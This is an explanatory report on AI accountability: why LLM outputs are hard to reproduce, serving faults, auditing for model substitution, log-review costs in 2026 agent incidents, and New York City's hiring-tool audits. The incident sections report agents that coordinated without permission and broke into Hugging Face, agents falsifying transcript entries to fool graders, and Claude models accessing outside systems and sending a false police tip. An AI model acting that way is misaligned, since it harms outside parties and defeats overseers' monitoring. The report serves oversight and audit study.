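An auditor who doubts a logged answer can send the same request to the same model and see whether the same answer comes back. A large language model often returns a different answer, even if the provider has kept every record and changed nothing, because the methods that make the service fast also make its arithmetic vary from one run to the next.

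### Why the same request gets different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token, and the software normally draws one at random, favouring high scores. Operators can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token. The same request should then produce the same text every time, but it often doesn't.

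The remaining variation starts with rounding, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230 + 4 = 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,230 + 8 = 1,240

In the first line, the machine rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 twice, so both 4s disappear. In the second, it adds the 4s together first, then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 up to 1,240.

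Providers process many users' requests together in a batch to keep their graphics chips (GPUs) busy, and the order of the additions for one request depends on the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. Suppose a request needs the sum 1,230 + 4 + 4 + 4, with each result rounded to three significant digits. If it is the only request, the software splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy. One adds 1,230 + 4 and gets 1,230, the other adds 4 + 4 and gets 8, and the combined result is 1,240. If four requests arrive together, there is enough work to give each processor whole sums, so a single processor adds this one from left to right and gets 1,230, even though the user's input is the same.

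In a real model the differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a difference can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the text before it, so the two answers then diverge. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to a small model one at a time and then again under load. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it.

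*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identified changing batch sizes as the main cause of nondeterministic output. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the company pointed out that a GPU gives exactly the same result when it repeats a typical calculation a thousand times. The arithmetic is repeatable as long as the whole batch is the same, but users can't see or control the other requests in the batch.

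For its main experiment, the company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave another Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems under three levels of load. The wording changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. An auditor who tests thousands of decisions for discrimination can therefore largely ignore such differences. They matter more to someone investigating a single refused loan, because close decisions are the most likely to flip. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources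 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also affect the answer, and that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, are especially unstable.

### The price of a repeatable answer

A model's output can be reproduced if the software adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations this way, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the repeatable version. Improving one component cut that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal. The company said it had not put much effort into optimising the code.

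Later that month, developers added a repeatable mode to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, with most cases between 25% and 45%, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. A single customer who needs a repeatable answer can slow everyone else in the batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all had to use the slower mode, and throughput fell to 415 tokens a second.

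Researchers found cheaper methods in 2026. Gond and colleagues let the model generate tokens at full speed, then recheck them in groups of a fixed size and redo any that differ. Only requests that need a reproducible output go through this check. That works for a bank that knows its loan decisions may be disputed, but not for a chatbot answer that nobody expected to matter. Zhao and colleagues fill each batch with dummy entries to a constant size, which wastes little computation when the server is busy but a lot when it is quiet.

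Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast GPU programs already add numbers in a fixed order, and that outputs become hard to reproduce because the system switches between these programs as the batch changes. Their system holds constant the few choices that cause the switching. Operators have to tune it to the traffic they expect, and in the worst case the researchers tested, the wrong tuning made answers take four times as long.

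| Method | Measured price of repeatability |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | 62% more time |
| SGLang's own mode, September 2025 | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | 3% longer median wait when 2% of requests need it |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | 68% more time for one generation step, against 356% for the standard method |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | 4% to 17% more time per token |

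The tests used different models and workloads, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the slowdown has clearly shrunk. The chatbot firm from the earlier example makes a profit of $0.004 on each answer. If each answer uses $0.002 of computing time and costs rise in proportion to running time, a 34% slowdown takes 17% of the firm's profit and a 10% slowdown takes 5%.

Repeatability has also become more useful to the firms themselves. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its own model, describes repeatable GPU programs with "minimal performance overhead" and lists debugging and consistent training among their benefits. In one of the training runs by Xin and colleagues, the model's performance collapsed with the normal software because the training and serving programs calculated slightly different scores, but it stayed stable with the repeatable version. In the decision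 rule, *b* has gone up and *c* has come down. But a firm can get these benefits by using the repeatable mode in its own laboratory while still serving customers with the faster one. If providers still don't offer repeatable answers for about 10% more, lack of demand will be a better explanation than cost.

Labeling a serving mode "deterministic" doesn't guarantee that a rerun will match. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM by comparing the models' raw scores digit for digit. Three of the four configurations passed every test on a Llama model, but all four failed some comparisons in every category on a Gemma model. Many of these mismatches would never change a word of the output, but a mismatch could do so when two words have nearly equal scores. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a formal proof, though it runs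 more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Zhao et al. and Xin et al. both promise identical answers only on the same hardware and software. To reproduce a March answer in September, an auditor would need the March software and the same type and number of chips.

### Faults behind an unchanged model name

Rounding produces small differences even in a system that is working properly. In August and September 2025, three faults in the serving system made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers, as the company explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

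| Fault | Period | Models | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; main fix 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted text | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No share given |
| Tokens wrongly dropped | 25 August to 12 September, depending on the model | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 | No share given |

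The routing fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this far more common. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who used the same model through Amazon's cloud service were affected much less, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of requests.

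A wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips caused the corrupted text. It occasionally gave high scores to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

The dropped tokens were the hardest to trace. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the highest-scoring tokens. An error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method discard the best token. The error depended on the batch size, on which operations ran before and after, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden the error until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

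Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and finishes the task. Complaints rose on 29 August, but the company had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to its servers. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults as resolved. Three days later the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

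Privacy limits also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer, noted this difficulty. But a program can count Thai characters in English answers without showing anyone the conversation, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters that runs before new software goes live.

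Cost pressure contributed to at least the third fault, because the approximate method existed to save time. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method and more precise arithmetic, and "accepted the minor efficiency impact", after finding that the exact method no longer carried a prohibitive penalty. This suggests that cost influenced the decision, although the complaints were also a strong reason to act. Limited testing may also have contributed to the fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically.

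Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. It told users about the change, but reversed it on 7 April after they complained.
- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, so that they would resume faster and more cheaply. A bug made the software delete reasoning at every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
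- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of tests had shown no harm, but a broader set later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

Speed was the stated reason for the first two changes. Once again, Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The company thanked users who had posted specific, reproducible examples. In a statement to Fortune (2026), it rejected the charge that it had not been open about the problems. It has since promised to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and has built tools that make such changes easier to audit.

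A log that recorded only the model's name would not have shown any of the six problems. To trace an answer from those weeks, an investigator would also need to know the server and its configuration, the type of chip, the standing instructions and the reasoning setting.

### The cost of watching a model run

Providers could record much more about each request, but detailed monitoring uses the same machines as the model. *LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise that Alibaba Cloud has used on thousands of chips for more than six months. A light monitor runs constantly and reduces throughput by less than 0.5%. It records request sizes, batch sizes and a few key events, and predicts how long each step should take. If a step takes much longer than predicted, the system can switch on deep tracing, which follows individual function calls and chip operations and adds about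 7% overhead.

For a provider that spends $10 million a year on computing, the light monitor would cost at most about $50,000, while constant deep tracing would cost around $700,000. Deep tracing also produces millions of entries per trace and can change the delays engineers want to measure.

This design suits engineers better than auditors. Deep tracing starts when something goes wrong, so it can't recover the details of requests that have already finished, and a complaint may arrive months after the request. The system also detects slow answers rather than bad ones, so a server that promptly returned Thai characters would not set off the alarm. An auditor gains more from a few facts recorded about every request than from a full trace of the rare slow ones.

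### Compressed and substituted models

A provider can also deliberately change the model without telling anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a provider charging for a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training) could save money by running one with 70 billion, or a compressed copy that stores each number with fewer digits. It might also send requests to another version because the advertised one is busy.

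Outsiders who want to check whether a provider has swapped or compressed a model can examine only its answers. One approach, fingerprinting, looks for patterns or distinctive replies that identify a model. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), fingerprinting can't detect compression because a compressed copy still behaves much like the original.

That paper proposes a statistical test instead. The tester runs a genuine copy of the model, collects many answers to each question, and checks where the provider's answer ranks among them on a numerical score. If the provider uses the same model, its answers should be spread evenly across the ranks. Bunching indicates a difference between the two. The researchers tried the test on compressed, retrained and replaced models, and on three public services. But the tester needs a trusted copy, which generally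 limits the method to models that anyone can download.

A dishonest provider can also recognise standard test questions and answer them with the genuine model, or substitute the cheaper model only occasionally. Rare substitution is hard to catch even when the provider isn't trying to hide it. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, as in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, there is a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) that 100 independent test requests will include no misrouted ones.

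Even a clear difference doesn't prove cheating. From outside, Anthropic's faults could have looked like a secret switch to a worse model. Conversely, a provider could blame a real substitution on rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that comparing an auditor's rerun with the original is not enough, since even a correct calculation may not match exactly. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service that settles disputes by rerunning requests, therefore requires results to be identical to the last bit. It argues that nobody could otherwise tell honest disagreement from dishonesty.

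### What a log can still prove

Most disputes don't need an exact rerun. If the provider stored the output and nobody has altered the log, it shows what the customer received. The provider can make tampering detectable with linked digital fingerprints, as in the ledger Ojewale and colleagues proposed. Storing the text is also far cheaper than making the model able to reproduce it.

An auditor who has the model version and settings can run the request 100 times and count the results. If 97 runs produce a refusal, the original refusal was typical of the system, and the auditor can then ask whether the system is fair. If only three do, the applicant was unlucky, and the bank has to explain why it let such an unstable result decide her case. To make this test possible, the bank needs to log the full configuration, not just the model's name.

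The random seed allows a stricter check. A seed is the starting number from which software generates its "random" choices, so anyone who knows it can repeat them. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use it to check an output token by token. The auditor gives a trusted copy of the model the logged text that precedes a token, calculates which token should come next with that seed, and compares it with the one in the log. The auditor repeats this for each token, always starting from the logged text, so one rounding difference can't throw off the rest of the comparison. A few mismatches are normal, but many suggest a different model or the wrong settings.

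The researchers estimate that the provider has no extra cost, because the output tokens serve as the evidence. The auditor pays for the rerun and needs a trusted copy of the model. If the model is closed, that requires access through the provider. The provider must also have kept the old version. If it deleted the March model in June, an auditor in September can still use the log to prove what the applicant was told, but nobody can check whether the March model would have produced that output.

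## AI agent incidents of 2026 and the cost of reading logs

A provider can keep full records and still not know what its systems have done, because someone has to read the records. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their AI agents had acted against outside organisations without permission. Both companies had logged their agents' work but learned of these acts days or months later. The main record was the transcript, a trace of one agent's run that often includes its written reasoning.

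### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills contacted one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had detected it. OpenAI's security software raised an alert about the company's own systems on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, and staff linked it to the intrusion the next day.

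OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the company took a compromised system offline. The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realise how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July.

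The cost of reading logs can't explain these lapses, because people read the warnings but misjudged them or didn't get them to someone who would act. Stopping a test also delays work, which may have influenced the decision in June, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

Cost more plausibly explains a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company already had software that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had used it mainly on agents that write the company's own code, not on research tests. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which suggests that the evidence was already available.

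OpenAI doesn't attribute the gap to cost. It extended the monitoring after a very public failure rather than after a fall in price, so the change doesn't show that price had been the obstacle. The company may not have expected research tests to be dangerous.

### Six days and $400,000

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its records, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

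They received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. AI agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went towards analysing the message board.

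OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. This check, which OpenAI repeated on a larger scale, showed that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

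The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct these within the limits of time and computing power, which comes close to giving cost as the reason they were missing. But OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions on request, so it had evidently recorded at least some of them, and it was matching them to the transcripts that took so much time and computing power.

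The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on times they already knew, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Small errors matter little in a history of the whole week, but an error of hours could reverse the order of two agents' actions.

Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, to try to fool the software that graded their work. The alterations METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

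Limits on access left other questions open. OpenAI had restricted access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so the investigators couldn't run it again to test why the agents behaved as they did. The agreed scope excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR said where it thought a removal mattered.

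METR took no payment, but it depended on OpenAI for access and the credits. It acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about the text, though it stands by its conclusions. Few independent groups could spend $400,000 on one inquiry, so the cost of reading logs can make investigators dependent on the company they are investigating.

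### Anthropic's transcripts and the police tip

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the first three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

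Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, far more than before, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's account is the best evidence in these incidents that cost pressure weakened a review. It doesn't mention money, but it says that volume and haste led Anthropic to take a shortcut, which missed some transcripts. Anthropic had good reason to hurry, since the victims needed to know. Expecting an outside reader helped, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing them for that reader.

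Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't judge most of the cases.

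More is known about one case because the police made a statement. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

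*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. That account is second-hand, and neither article gives a reason for the delay, so there is no good basis for blaming cost. The police had a record of the tip the whole time. Their spam filter prevented any harm, but it also made it unlikely that anyone would read the tip and ask who had sent it.

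| Act | Date | How the developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Gathering transcripts for METR in August | About 7 months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | Security alert on 19 July, linked to the break-in on 20 July | 8 to 9 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Not reported | More than 2 months |

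### Why reading is the bottleneck

METR says many of the 1,300 transcripts are millions of tokens long. If the average was five million tokens, at about four bytes each, the full set would be 26 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. But it would contain nearly five billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to finish it.

AI models read transcripts far faster than people do, but people have to check their work. METR's analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, and reading these replaced reading the transcripts as the bottleneck. The reports were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators ran twelve searches over the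 full set of transcripts but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

The investigators also worried about bias. To read the transcripts, they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR noticed no outright lies but wasn't confident it would have caught them. Using a different company's model as a second reader would reduce this risk, but it would cost more and require the developer to share its transcripts with a competitor.

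Some misconduct is also hard to see in any one transcript. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that each agent's part in a joint plan may look harmless by itself. Reviewers would have to connect messages across many runs, which takes more work than reading each run separately.

### Random samples

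A firm that can't read everything can read a random share *s* of its agents' runs. If a fault occurs in *k* runs, the chance of missing it in any one of them is 1 − *s*, and the chance of missing it in all of them is (1 − *s*)^*k*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With a 1% sample, the firm has about a 5% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in five runs and a 63% chance of seeing one that occurs in 100. To have a 95% chance, it would have to read 45% of its runs for the first fault and 3% for the second. For a single event, such as the police tip, the chance equals the share of runs it reads.

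Random sampling would have worked much better on the Hugging Face attack, because so many agents took part. A 1% sample of the agents in the test would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one of the 700 attackers. METR puts the number of agents in the test in the tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, a 1% sample would be 300 transcripts. Each of METR's twelve searches cost at most about $25 per transcript, so one search of the sample would have cost at most about $7,500, a trivial sum for OpenAI.

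Reviewers would also have had to read the sample promptly. A few hours after the message board started, only about 50 agents had found it, so a 1% sample would have had roughly a 40% chance of including one of them. The attack drew in hundreds of agents within a day, so a weekly review would have found it after the damage was done.

The formula also holds only if the reader recognises a fault on seeing it. If a reader notices only half the faults, a 1% sample is equivalent to a 0.5% sample, and the chance of catching a fault that occurs in 100 runs falls from 63% to 39%. METR missed the altered entries in the transcripts in its first search for deception, and OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June without grasping its importance. Training readers or improving their instructions may therefore help as much as a larger sample.

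### Cheap signals first

A firm can scan all its runs with simple software and pass the suspicious ones to a more careful reader, instead of choosing runs at random. Anthropic did this with its 481 million transcripts. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. At an invented price of five cents per review, reviewing the flagged transcripts would cost $460,000, compared with $24 million for reviewing all of them.

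Such a scan finds only the kind of fault it is designed to find. Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but a weak test, since the company had designed the search with those incidents in mind. A search for internet access would do little to single out the police tip, because Anthropic had told Claude to carry out tasks on randomly selected webpages, which made internet access normal in that test.

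In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how well cheap signals identify failing runs. They gave a team of three AI agents 165 questions from GAIA, a test of research and tool use. Software checked each trace for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions, failing tools and searches that found nothing new. The agents failed to produce a usable answer to 67 questions, and the software had given a warning in 56 of those runs. It also gave warnings in 27 runs that did produce a usable answer.

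| Runs that someone reads | Number read | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 165 | 67 |
| A random half | 83 | About 34 |
| Only those with a warning | 83 | 56 |

A reviewer who followed the warnings would find about two-thirds more failures than one who read the same amount at random. On average, failed runs with a warning used 58% of their tokens after the first warning, so a firm could have stepped in.

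The study's closer checks used small samples. Another model graded 30 of the usable answers and found only 12 correct, so a run can end normally and still be wrong. The researchers checked whether the evidence supported the answer in ten traces. They also tried changing the agents' behaviour after a warning on ten tasks, only one of which failed after a warning. The study measures wasted computing rather than misconduct, and an agent that breaks rules efficiently might trigger none of these warnings.

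Even so, similar signals might have helped OpenAI find the message board. Its hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. A reviewer who started with long runs on unsolved tasks would have had a good chance of finding the board, though this pattern is easier to see in hindsight.

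The most sensible approach is probably to read every run with a warning and a small random sample of the rest. In the study by Li and colleagues, a 10% sample of the 82 runs without a warning would have meant reading about eight more runs and finding, on average, one more failure. The gain is small, but without the sample the firm wouldn't know that its software was missing any failures.

Both companies have moved towards checking runs automatically as they happen. OpenAI wants its monitoring software to cover every task in which a model uses tools, and to alert staff to anything worrying within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking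 can prevent harm that a later review could only discover, but false alarms will interrupt legitimate work, which gives firms a reason to make the software less sensitive.

### Which incidents firms must report

Laws on incident reporting could give firms more reason to read their logs, but they didn't cover much of what happened in 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, notes that California officials considered the Hugging Face break-in below the threshold for mandatory reporting, despite the state's new law on frontier developers. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

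GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as incidents that occur during a model's training, testing or internal use. The false police tip would probably count as a near miss, since a spam filter stopped it. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already asked companies to log incidents systematically and have the serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

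Another of GovAI's recommendations is that the rules specify which data developers must preserve. METR's difficulties suggest what investigators would need:

- the exact time of every action, stored in the transcript itself;
- complete transcripts, including the parts that OpenAI's lost when test environments reset;
- messages between agents, with a reliable way to identify the sender;
- a copy of the log that the agents can't alter;
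- the model itself, in a form that investigators can run.

The first four would have saved METR much of the work of reconstructing the incident. The last depends mainly on access, because OpenAI had kept the model but wouldn't let the investigators use it. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways of tracing an act to the agent responsible. This would have helped the Philadelphia police, who didn't know that an AI model had written the tip until its maker told them.

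A reporting duty can also discourage firms from reading their logs. If companies have to report only the incidents they know about, the one that reads its logs most carefully will have the most to report and may look the least safe. In the earlier decision rule, this raises *G*, the damage that a record can do to the firm that holds it. GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that would give some protection to companies that report early and candidly. These would lower *G*, but a company could still save money by not reading its logs, so regulators would also need to ask how many runs it reviews and how it chooses them.

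## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

A company that decides for itself how closely to check its AI can save money by checking less. Since July 2023, New York City has tried to take that choice away from employers that use software to pick job candidates. Local Law 144 requires them to hire an outsider to test the software for bias every year, and to publish the results. It was the first law to require independent audits of commercial machine-learning systems; Illinois will begin requiring audits of frontier developers in 2028.

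### Which tools the law covers

The city council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it. According to the department's notice of the final rule (2023), an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

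Employers must notify candidates ten business days before using an automated hiring tool, according to *Pramana* (2026), a technical paper on checking the claims of AI systems. *NYC Local Law 144*, by DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these audits, lists what the notice must tell candidates: that the employer uses such a tool, what the tool assesses, what data it uses, how long the employer keeps the data and how to request an alternative process. An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

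The law applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers a résumé-scoring program if the employer gives its score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not if the score gets 30% and the interviews 35% each. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, attribute this narrow definition to industry lobbying and report that it led most companies to consider their tools exempt.

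The law also does not set a passing score. An employer can keep using a badly biased tool if it publishes the figures, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

Auditors compare how often the tool favours each group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool sends on to the next stage. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate for the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give this example:

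| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Sent to the next stage | 50 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had chosen one fewer woman, it would have been 0.78.

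If a tool gives scores instead of choosing people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias at the top of the scale. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if there are hardly any women in the top 5% that an employer interviews.

The audit must cover sex, race and combinations of the two, such as Black women. Almost no model card on Hugging Face reports that much. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so audits often report no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

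Applicants of unknown race or sex don't count towards the ratio either, although the audit must include their number. Leaving them out can change the result a great deal. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 0.27, and their impact ratio 0.53. If it selected them all, the women's rate would be 90/150, or 0.60, which is higher than the men's.

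Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for real audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, where all the unidentified applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers consider that case unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

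### A search of 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

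Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have put the report somewhere obscure or kept it private. It may also send its notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many are required to.

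Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some other employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. More than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but the law covers only some of that software.

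Old audits are also easily lost, because the city keeps no central collection and employers or auditors often replaced an earlier report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or published later. Even two reports on the same product may not be comparable, because without version numbers readers can't tell whether the vendor changed it in between.

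### Missing data and reluctant vendors

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. They found that the audit calculation was easy but getting the data for it was often hard. The law applies to the employer, but the vendor usually holds the data and may consider it confidential. One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance and that his firm had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made the data harder to get. Hospitals had met the same problem when they asked how their software worked.

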